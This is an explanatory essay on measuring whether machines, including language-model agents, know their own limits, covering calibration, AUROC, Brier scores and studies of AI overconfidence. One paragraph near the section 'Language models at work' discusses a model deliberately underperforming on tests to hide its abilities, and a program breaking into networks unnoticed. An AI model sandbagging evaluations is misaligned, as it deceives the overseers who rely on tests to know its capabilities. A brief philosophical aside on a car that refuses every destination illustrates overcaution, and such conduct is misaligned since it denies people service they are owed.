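A machine with a perfect record may also still fail. If it fails at a rate *q*, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on plausible values of *q* is the rate that would produce a perfect record 5% of the time. For small *q*, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 flawless searches, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300, about 1%. After 3,000 flawless runs in a simulation like Colonel Helfrich's, it could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

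These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the machine is as likely to succeed in each trial as on the mission. If the drone passes through one room ten times and gets it right each time, the leader learns little more than from a single pass. Testing it in a hundred rooms of one building on a clear morning is better, but still only provides evidence about that building in good conditions.

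### How a good record can mislead

A single success rate can hide the error that matters most. Suppose the drone searches 100 rooms, ten of which have someone inside. It detects someone in six of those ten and correctly reports the other 90 rooms as empty. It is correct for 96% of the rooms, but a drone that reported every room as empty would be correct for 90%. The leader should keep a separate record for the occupied rooms, where six successes in ten give a mean of only 0.58.

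Relying on the same drone's reports can also become more dangerous in a different building. In the first building, 4 of its 94 reports of an empty room were wrong (about 4%). Suppose it then searches an apartment block at night, where 50 rooms in 100 have someone inside, and again misses four people in ten. It will report 70 rooms as empty, and 20 of them (about 29%) will have someone inside. The drone finds people as well as it did before, but skipping a room it reports as empty is now much riskier.

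Changed conditions can make the machine less accurate. If it reports correctly on 80 of 100 rooms, it might be right about 76 of 80 rooms with clear air but only 4 of 20 with dust. The overall estimate of its accuracy is then 79%, but the separate estimates are 94% in clear air and 23% in dust. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how well a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's different functions and modes. They mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation failed. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. The equipment had lost its satellite signal and was estimating the ship's position from speed and heading, so its good record with a signal no longer applied.

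Dividing the record by condition widens the range around each estimate, because 100 trials spread evenly over ten conditions leave only ten in each. A unit can't test every combination of light, dust and damage, so it makes more sense to run most of the tests in the few conditions that are both likely on a mission and likely to affect the machine.

Test cases are often easier than real ones. A manufacturer may demonstrate a drone in tidy rooms with a volunteer standing in the middle. A unit's own records can have the same problem if it sends the drone into easy rooms and people into difficult ones. Mission records also tend to make the drone look more accurate than it is, because the crew learns of an error when they search a room for a reported person and find nobody, but may never learn of one when they skip a room the drone reported as empty. Searching a random sample of the skipped rooms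 afterward would give the leader a fairer count of the drone's errors.

After a software update, the crew is in effect deciding whether to trust a new machine. The new version may be better on average and still fail in rooms where the old one succeeded, including rooms the crew has learned not to double-check. If the update was small, the old record is still useful, but counting it in full would be rash. One compromise is to give it less weight. If the leader counts each old report as a tenth of a report, 80 correct in 100 becomes 8 in 10, and the range widens again to between 48% and 94%. The tenth is a judgment about how much the software has changed, so the unit should also test the new version in the rooms where it tested the old one.

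A machine's ability can also be uneven in ways that people don't expect from a colleague. A rescuer who can find a child under a collapsed staircase can presumably see an adult sitting on a chair, so success at the hard task is good evidence about the easy one. But a drone that learned from pictures of people standing up might recognize a standing figure through smoke too thick for a rescuer to see through, and then miss someone lying on the floor in daylight. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI quiz player that had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. It reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon instead of nitrogen. Most people who knew the method would have got the sum right. Tests should therefore include tasks that seem too easy to be worth testing.

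### Quiz teams with AI teammates

Gor and colleagues' study, published in May 2026, tested how well people judge unfamiliar machines when they have to work out the machines' track records themselves. In two tournaments, 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams worked with 16 AI agents. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp and weren't told how accurate each one was. The agents' accuracy on the study's questions ranged from 30% to 80%, and they were strong in different subjects. Each team picked two agents before each round.

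The teams picked fairly well. At the in-person tournament, the order in which they chose the agents had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the points the agents earned, where 1 would be a perfect match. Online the correlation was 0.57, which could have been due to chance because there were only eight agents.

Some questions required the teams to depend on an agent before seeing its answer. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt the question to answer it, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. A team could mute an agent to stop it from interrupting for the rest of the game but would still see its suggestions on other questions, so a team could use an agent's knowledge while distrusting its judgment about when to answer. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" after a clue about a large-headed man in a colorful top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the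 agent.

The researchers estimate that muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving their agents on would have. The teams muted at the best moment only 9% of the time, and 73% of their decisions came too late. But the best moment was the one a person would have chosen if they already knew the questions and the agents' answers. A team without that knowledge needs to see some mistakes first. If it starts from the flat distribution, a single wrong answer from an unknown agent leaves a 95% range for the agent's accuracy of about 1% to 84%. The Willy Wonka answer may have justified quicker action because it was such a bad mistake, though it was weak evidence of how the agent would do on other topics, such as military history.

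On the other questions, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw its two agents' answers, explanations and stated confidence before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent's 59%. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, above the 78% a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two agents' answers.

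The researchers count it as under-reliance when a team keeps its own wrong answer even though an agent has the right one. This happened in 3.9% of the cases where it could have. Over-reliance, in which a team gave up a correct answer for an agent's wrong one, happened in 1.7%. The under-reliance figure makes the teams look slightly better than they were, because it leaves out cases where a team abandoned its wrong answer but chose the answer of an agent that was also wrong. When the players didn't know the answer and had to work out which agent was right, they succeeded 83% of the time.

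With practice, teams got better at choosing between agents that disagreed. The share of these choices they got right rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Reputation seems to explain only part of the improvement. When the agents disagreed and a team revised its answer, players who relied on their own knowledge of the subject were right about nine times in ten. Those who went by an agent's reputation were right 69% of the time, although there were only about 13 such cases. A track record shows how far to trust a machine in general, but someone who can judge a particular answer directly may do better.

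The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question writers targeted known weaknesses of AI. The agents' scores are therefore weak evidence of how current systems would perform. How people respond to agreement and disagreement may have changed less.

Agreement had by far the largest effect on reliance. When one agent confirmed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, under-reliance rose from 3.9% to 64.5%. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which may be part of the explanation. But a second source that agrees is real evidence, and this figure comes only from cases where the agreement was misleading. A team that always kept confirmed answers would also have kept many correct ones. We can't tell whether the players gave agreement too much weight without knowing how often confirmed answers were right.

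Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose two drones each miss one person in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same person only 4% of the time, so the leader has good reason to be reassured when both report that a room is empty. But if they run the same software, and it fails to recognize an arm under plaster, both could miss the same person as much as 20% of the time. The leader would then learn more by sending in a search dog than by sending in a second identical drone.

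## Assess whether the machine knows what it does not know

If a drone reports correctly on eight rooms in ten, the rescue leader can't tell which two reports are wrong. A search dog might find the mistakes, but it would be quicker if the drone marked its doubtful reports. A doctor who is right nine times in ten but sounds equally sure every time has the same shortcoming. An organization can test a machine for this by counting right and wrong answers, much as it does when testing competence, but it also has to record how sure the machine was of each answer.

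### Why trustworthiness includes knowing one's limits

In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of a paper published in 2012, Jones distinguishes basic trustworthiness, which is competence and responsiveness to being counted on, from rich trustworthiness, which adds reliable signals of what others can count on one to do. Those signals matter because a skilled and willing colleague is of little use if nobody knows what to ask them for. Sending them also requires skill in judging one's own competence. Jones wants people to avoid both advertising skills they lack and hiding skills they have.

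People send these signals whether or not they mean to, because others draw conclusions from shared expectations. A trustworthy person therefore sometimes has to override the signal by warning others to expect less. A drone's record also creates expectations. After twenty good reports, the crew expects the next one to be good too. If dust has since covered the camera, a report of "empty" without a warning does not correct that expectation. Engineers can build in a warning for such cases and test whether the drone gives it at the right moments.

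Hawley reaches a similar conclusion by way of commitments. *How to be trustworthy* (Hawley, 2019) defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments and treats an assertion as a promise to speak truthfully. Someone who sincerely reports that a room is empty can still break that promise by being wrong. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Hawley (2015) describes the "grandly overconfident person", who may be very nice but overestimates his abilities and lets people down. The opposite vice is over-caution, found in people who hedge every offer and volunteer nothing for fear of getting it wrong. According to the University of St Andrews' *How to be Trustworthy* (2019), Hawley thinks taking on too few commitments can make someone a bad colleague. So Hawley can still find fault with Simion and Kelp's self-driving car that refuses every destination.

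A test of self-assessment therefore has to catch a drone that doubts every report as well as one that doubts none.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose drones A and B each report how many people are in each of 100 rooms, and each gets 80 rooms right. Drone A gives 90% confidence for every room. Drone B gives 95% confidence for 70 rooms and gets 66 of them right. It gives 45% confidence for the other 30 and gets 14 right. Three measures show how much the drones differ.

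**Confidence calibration** is how closely a machine's stated probabilities match its results. A perfectly calibrated machine is right 90% of the time when it states 90%, 60% of the time when it states 60%, and so on. Drone A is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Drone B is very well calibrated, since it is right 94% of the time when it states 95% and 47% of the time when it states 45%.

**Discrimination** is how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct report came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 80 correct reports and 20 incorrect ones, 1,600 pairs are possible. All of Drone A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC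 is 0.5. Drone B gives the correct report higher confidence in 66 × 16 = 1,056 pairs, and another 488 are ties, so its AUROC is (1,056 + 244) / 1,600, or about 0.81.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the report was correct and 0 if it was incorrect. Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Lower is better, and a machine that always stated 50% would score 0.25. Each of Drone A's correct reports adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and each incorrect one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.11 for Drone B.

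An engineer could easily fix Drone A's calibration by making it state 80% every time. Its Brier score would fall only from 0.17 to 0.16, and its AUROC would stay at 0.5. The leader would have a more accurate number but still wouldn't know which rooms to search again. Searching the 30 rooms that Drone B marked 45% would uncover 16 of its 20 mistakes, while searching 30 of Drone A's rooms at random would uncover about six.

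A third drone shows why the Brier score can't replace the other two measures. Drone C behaves exactly like Drone B but gives 99% where B gives 95%, and 90% where B gives 45%.

| Drone | Stated confidence | Average overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all rooms | 10 points | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| B | 95% for 70 rooms, 45% for 30 | None | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| C | 99% for 70 rooms, 90% for 30 | 16 points | 0.81 | 0.17 |

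Drones A and C have the same Brier score, but C is much more useful to a leader who has seen its record. C has the same AUROC as B because it ranks the rooms in the same order, and AUROC depends only on that order. Once the leader learns that C's "90%" means slightly less than an even chance, C is as useful as B. No such correction would help with A, because its confidence levels give the leader no way to sort the rooms.

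The Brier score does have one advantage in that a machine can't improve it by exaggerating its confidence. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the machine states *q*, its expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. AUROC lacks this property because inflating every number can leave the AUROC unchanged, as Drone C shows.

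### Before and after the attempt

A machine can estimate its chance of success before it starts a task or after it finishes. An estimate made before the drone enters a dusty room helps the leader decide whether to send it, while one made after it reports helps the leader decide whether to believe the report. One would expect the second estimate to be better, because by then the drone has seen the room.

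People seem to judge their own performance better in hindsight. Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to predict how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and recognizing hand-drawn sketches, and afterward to estimate how well they had done. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that both groups were overconfident beforehand. Cash gives the example of people who predict 18 right answers, get 15 and then estimate 16. The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident afterward. Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognize about 10 of 20 sketches, recognized fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognized more than 14.

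Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found something similar among AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than a standard review afterward, though the difference was not always significant. This may be because an agent reviewing its own work mostly sees the steps that led it to think it had finished. Consistent with this, calibration was best when the researchers told the agent to search for bugs during the review. A buyer who tests only one kind of estimate shouldn't assume that the other is at least as good.

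### How a robot can compute its own confidence

Nobody knows exactly how a chatbot arrives at the confidence it states. A more transparent method is possible for a robot that plans with an explicit model of its task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which calculates confidence from the robot's own planning.

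One example is a self-driving truck that has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The planning software models this as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and a reward for each step. The truck loses 100 points for every step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 on arrival. A solver program then looks for a policy (a rule that picks an action in every situation) with the highest expected total reward.

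The method asks about five things that could go wrong:

- **User intent.** Did the software translate the person's wishes into the right rewards?
- **Model and data.** Does its model of the roads and the gang match what it observes?
- **Solver quality.** Is its plan about as good as a more thorough solver's would be?
- **Expected outcome.** If it follows the plan, are the likely results good enough?
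- **Past experience.** How did it do on similar tasks before?

So far Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations for the expected outcome and for solver quality. The outcome score takes four steps:

1. A person sets the lowest acceptable total. With a standard of zero, the truck has to arrive uncaught within ten steps.
2. The software simulates the plan thousands of times and records the total from each run.
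3. It averages the surplus above the standard, counting runs that fall short as zero, and averages the shortfall below the standard in the same way. Call these averages *U* and *L*.
4. The score is (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*). It runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the standard.

If a plan ends 25 points above the standard half the time and 5 points below it the other half, *U* is 12.5 and *L* is 2.5, so the score is about 0.67. This is not a probability of success, and it would be a mistake to read it as one. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of ending 90 points above the standard, and otherwise ending 2 points below it, also scores 0.67, although it falls short nine times in ten. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different prospects can share a score. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, they suggest using the chances of exceeding and missing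 the standard in place of *U* and *L*. The first plan would then score 0 and the second −0.8. A tester can convert this version back into a probability and calculate its Brier score. (AUROC works with either version, since it needs only an order.)

In one typical simulation, the truck had the best possible plan and still scored below zero, because the gang caught it slightly more often than not. The task was too hard, and a better planner would not have helped. The score rose when the researchers gave the truck a road network with more escape routes.

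Solver quality covers the opposite case, in which the task is feasible but the planning is poor. A robot on the move rarely has time to find the best plan, so it uses a fast solver that considers only some possible futures. To judge the result, it needs to know what a slower and better solver would have achieved:

1. Before deployment, engineers run a slow "trusted" solver on many sample tasks and simulate the totals its plans earn. For the truck they used 341 randomly generated road-network problems.
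2. They train a statistical model to predict those totals from features of the task, such as the number of intersections.
3. Given a new task, the robot makes its own quick plan and simulates the totals.
4. The software compares the two sets of totals. It considers how much they overlap, which has the higher average, and how large the gap is compared with the range of totals in the training tasks. The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the quick plan is as good as the trusted one.

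On a network of 13 intersections, solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well as a trusted solver that looked nine steps ahead. On a network of 45, seven or ten steps was far too few, and only solvers that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead matched the trusted solver, which looked 25 ahead. A truck that had done well in the small network could have received a low score before it set out in the large one. In the large network, however, a solver that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead. The researchers suspect that the others detected just enough danger to make the truck wait, which lost points.

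Both calculations rely on the robot's model of the world without checking it. If a drone's model assumes a clean camera, every simulated run has a clean camera, and the scores stay high even in dust. The factor for model and data is supposed to catch this, but it is one of the three that still have no worked-out method. The outcome score also depends on what the person chose to measure. A drone judged by the number of rooms it covers could be very confident of meeting that standard, and correct, even if the standard is the wrong one. Despite these gaps, the scores seem useful to a supervisor. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) reports that in a simulation with 255 people, those who saw either score made better decisions about whether to dispatch the truck.

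### Language models at work

Most AI agents built on language models have no explicit planning model to analyze, so researchers ask them for their probability of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) reports three experiments on estimates that models make before or during a task.

In the first experiment, researchers gave models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task, and separately tried to solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5). More capable models were not generally better at this. Among Anthropic's Claude models, the more capable ones were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they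 could solve, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving its "advance" estimate. The results may therefore understate what those models can do with time to think.

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row, each a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. It could accept or decline each offer, and it could see the results of the jobs it had already taken. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting or declining every offer would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect self-knowledge would earn 50 cents per offer.

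Accepting a job with a chance *p* of success earns 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, so a risk-neutral model should accept whenever *p* is above one half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates and some risk aversion, but those estimates were too high. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80% when it is really 50%, the job appears to earn 60 cents on average but actually earns nothing on average.

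Only some models learned from failure. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often as before and made roughly zero profit. Sonnet 3.5 improved its results by becoming choosier, much as the leader could learn to discount Drone C's "90%". Its AUROC did not improve, so it was making better use of the ability it already had to tell tasks it could do from tasks it couldn't. But no model fully corrected itself, since all of them still predicted success more than half the time after failing half of their tasks.

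The finding that the models chose nearly rationally shows only that their choices fitted some consistent attitude to risk, not that the choices were good, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude from the same choices they were testing. They also had to assume that a model's stated confidence is what guides its decisions. Stated confidence did strongly predict what the models did, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that the link is causal. But *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes models that ask for help even when asking is certain to lose them points, so nearly rational choices in one game are not a reason to expect them everywhere.

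The third experiment followed ten models through 499 longer software repairs and asked for a new estimate after every step. Most models' estimates did not improve as they got to know each problem, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. After finishing, only four of the ten models could distinguish their successes from their failures significantly better than after the first step. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved this distinction, but they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail, which eventually undid the improvement. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

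For several of these models, rising confidence mostly reflected how long the agent had been working, so someone who watches it climb over an hour could easily mistake it for a sign that the job is going well.

Poor self-assessment offers people some protection against a machine with bad intentions. A program trying to break into a network unnoticed needs to know which attempts would fail. A model that deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities needs to know which questions it could have answered. Barkan and colleagues point out that an overconfident model will score lower than it meant to, and testers may notice. Better self-assessment would remove this protection, so an organization should welcome the improvement only in a machine whose goals it has also tested.

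### Whether training helps

Ordinary training can make self-assessment worse. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, cites research in which calibration declined after reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues tested whether the same method could improve self-assessment by rewarding it directly. They trained six small open models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system.

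The researchers had a model attempt each problem five times to find out what it could do. They then tried several ways of teaching it to predict the result. One was to train it to reproduce the correct decision for each problem. Another was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote a short explanation and a decision and earned a point if the decision was right.

Models trained to copy the decisions often lost much of their ability, keeping on average only 34% in mathematics and 20% in science. Their self-assessments also became inaccurate, because the decisions they had learned described what they could do before the training. One model, Qwen3-4B, matched those decisions more and more closely while its real ability declined. A manufacturer that updates a drone's software without retesting its confidence could make a similar but milder mistake.

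Reinforcement learning worked much better. On mathematics, it raised Qwen3-4B's macro F1 score from 0.51 to 0.80, with no loss of ability. (Macro F1 averages how well the model identifies problems it can solve and problems it can't, and a perfect score is 1.) It was the best method in most comparisons, but two other methods did better in science for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. Some of the skill carried over to new subjects. Before training, two models chose to attempt all 722 programming problems. After training on mathematics or science alone, they passed some of them on, and their scores rose from about 0.4 to over 0.6 at best.

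The training taught the models something about themselves, not just which problems are hard for everyone. Yang and colleagues compared each model's decisions with its own successes and with those of an unrelated model. The decisions followed the model's own successes more closely, even after the researchers allowed for the overlap between the two sets of results. The correlations were modest, at 0.22 to 0.32.

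Another comparison shows why average calibration is not enough. A version of Qwen3-4B trained on explanations written by a stronger model chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Although these rates nearly matched, only 79% of its decisions about whether to attempt a problem were correct, because it often attempted problems it could not solve and skipped ones it could. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct decisions to 88%.

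A model's decision to "solve" a problem is also weaker evidence that it will succeed than it seems. In mathematics, the researchers counted a problem as solvable if at least one of the five attempts succeeded. A problem that the model solves one time in five has a 67% chance of being counted as solvable, yet the model will usually fail on its next attempt. For a drone that gets one pass through a room, the training would have to reward predictions about a single attempt.

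### Models released since

The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main finding, that models overestimate themselves, still holds for most newer models, particularly on difficult work. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on computer tasks before acting. All were overconfident, the large GLM-5.2 by 13 points and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its estimate, but by less than its success rate fell, so the gaps grew by two or three points.

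There are now exceptions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident and had the best Brier score, 0.103. Two models beat the human tester, which is encouraging, but the comparison includes only one person. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found Anthropic's Fable 5 close to calibrated on straightforward questions and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. It also gave nearly every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%, so, as with Drone A, users had little basis for telling which answers were more reliable.

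These results fit the earlier trend of improvement among Claude models and suggest that a buyer can't use a model's general ability to infer how accurately it assesses itself. But both tests involve answering questions, and a model that is well calibrated on those may still misjudge a long task it hasn't begun.

The finding that models do better than chance at telling which problems they can solve is less secure. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) reports an unusually hard test. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, but more often than not it had given higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled than to those it didn't. Some of the overconfidence probably comes from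 letting the model choose the problems. If its estimates err in both directions, the problems it rates highest will include many on which it overestimated its chances.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in four families of open models, which were most confident when they were making things up. Their confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. In theory, a user could reverse this signal and trust the hesitant answers, which would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. That would be dangerous unless the user first confirmed that the signal is also reversed on their own questions.

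### Testing self-assessment on the job

Results differ so much between models and tasks that a unit has to test its own machine on the tasks that machine will perform. The unit should record the machine's estimated probability of success before and after each attempt, calculate AUROC and calibration separately, and repeat the test after every software update.

The test needs enough mistakes to be informative. Drone B's AUROC of 0.81 is based on only 20 incorrect reports, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.91, by the method Barkan and colleagues used for their margins of error. If a drone made only two mistakes in 100 rooms, the unit would learn almost nothing about whether the drone can recognize its own errors. Difficult rooms are more informative because they produce more mistakes.

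A mix of easy and difficult rooms can also inflate the AUROC. Suppose Drone B's 70 confident reports all came from clear rooms and its 30 doubtful ones from dusty rooms. Its AUROC would still be 0.81, but among the dusty rooms alone it would be 0.5, and the leader could have seen the dust without the drone's help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two small language models doing simulated household tasks. In the first few steps, their confidence separated the tasks they tended to succeed at from the others very well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. Among attempts at the same task, the AUROC fell to 0.61 for one model and 0.46 for the other. Over the whole attempt, a rule that lowered the confidence with every step, and used no other information about the agent, did better than either model's own estimate.

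Such a machine can help a leader choose which rooms to send it into, but it can't show whether a given search went well. To find out which kind of knowledge a drone has, the unit can send it through the same dusty room several times, moving the dummy each time, and check whether its confidence is lower on the passes when it misses the dummy.

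## Get the machine's confidence across to the person

A machine can detect its own failure correctly and still let people down if nobody notices the warning. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. About 33 and a half hours later the ship hit a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. (The report also gives "more than 34 hours", which is roughly the time since the ship left the pier.)

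The receiver signaled the change in four ways, and none of them alerted the officers:

- **Sound.** It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second, in the chart room behind the main console.
- **Display.** It showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" continuously, in very small characters on a screen about three inches high.
- **Data.** It marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's designers had expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions, so their software never checked the mark.
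- **Switch.** It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The officers knew what the letters meant. Every hour they plotted the ship's position from coordinates on the same small screen, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. They seem to have relied instead on a loud alarm in the autopilot, which had usually sounded when the satellite signal failed on earlier voyages. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 meters. This time the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading instruments, so the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

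The officers missed other clues too. Lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the ship's planned route, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing. Because the satellite receiver showed the ship on course, he had told the captain that he had seen a buoy when he had not. After the grounding, the captain had another navigation system on board checked. It used radio signals from land and showed the ship's true position.

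The NTSB wanted critical alarms to keep sounding until someone silences them. That would have worked here, but crews may turn off an alarm that sounds too often. The ship also had a depth alarm, which the crew normally set to zero in harbor to stop it from sounding constantly. On this voyage nobody had changed it back. At its usual setting of three meters, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

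A search drone could therefore use different signals for different kinds of doubt. If it sounded an alarm for every room where it had low confidence, the rescue leader would probably mute the alarm. A colored mark on the map is enough for a room the drone is unsure about, as long as the mark appears beside the word "empty" and not on another screen. A covered camera affects every later report, so it warrants an alarm that sounds until someone silences it.

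### How people react to a confident mistake

Once people notice how confident a source is, they have to decide how much weight to give that confidence. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In the second of their two experiments with college students, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one with some doubt. People found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day. They then found the unconfident witness more credible, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

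Both witnesses had made a mistake about something unrelated to the accident. But the confident witness had been sure of something false, which made that witness's certainty about the accident less convincing. In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People favored witnesses whose level of confidence was justified.

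A simple calculation shows why one confident mistake can matter so much. Suppose that 80% of witnesses who sound certain are wrong 5% of the time, and the other 20% are blusterers who are wrong 40% of the time. One mistake raises the chance that a given witness is a blusterer from 20% to (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 67%. A mistake by an unconfident witness surprises listeners much less.

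If people judge machines in the same way, then after an error the leader will keep more confidence in a drone that reports doubt than in one that never does. But this depends on people finding out about the errors. A leader who skips a room because of a wrong report may never learn that someone was inside, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* learned of their error only when the ship stopped. Until people discover the errors, they will trust the source that sounds most certain more. A manufacturer's demonstration is usually too short to reveal a confident mistake, so a buyer should be wary of being impressed by a drone that never reports doubt.

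### When a pair does better than its better member

Two people who share their confidence can sometimes make better decisions together than either would alone. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), pairs of people watched two very brief displays of striped patches. In one display, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person decided alone which display contained that patch, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, *s*, which is higher for someone who can detect smaller differences in contrast.

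They compared four accounts of what the members of a pair might share. The last two columns of the table show what each account predicts for the pair if the better member's sensitivity is 1.

| What the pair shares | Pair's sensitivity | Partner equally good | Partner's sensitivity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
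| Choices, plus knowledge of who is usually right | The larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence in each choice | (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2 | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| What each person saw and how reliable it was | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 1.41 | 1.02 |

The results fitted the third account best. Its formula follows from treating a person's confidence as the strength of what they saw divided by the noise in their own vision. For a person with sensitivity *s* and a contrast difference *d*, this confidence averages *s* × *d* and varies randomly from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. Adding two people's confidence gives an average of (*s*₁ + *s*₂) × *d* and a standard deviation of √2, so the pair's sensitivity is (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. A weak partner adds as much noise as a strong one, but less signal. The pair therefore beats its better member only if the weaker one has more than √2 − 1, or about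 41%, of the better one's sensitivity.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar sensitivity did better together than their better member did alone. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one or both people's displays. Pairs still benefited from working together when both displays were equally noisy, but not reliably when only one was. When the weaker member had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity, most of the pairs' joint results were worse than the better member's alone.

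Two more experiments separated talking from learning the right answers. In one, 14 pairs could share only their choices, and a computer picked one member to settle each disagreement. These pairs did no better than their better members, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they still outperformed their better members. So to improve on its better member, a pair needed to know how sure each person was on each trial, and a partner's general record was not enough.

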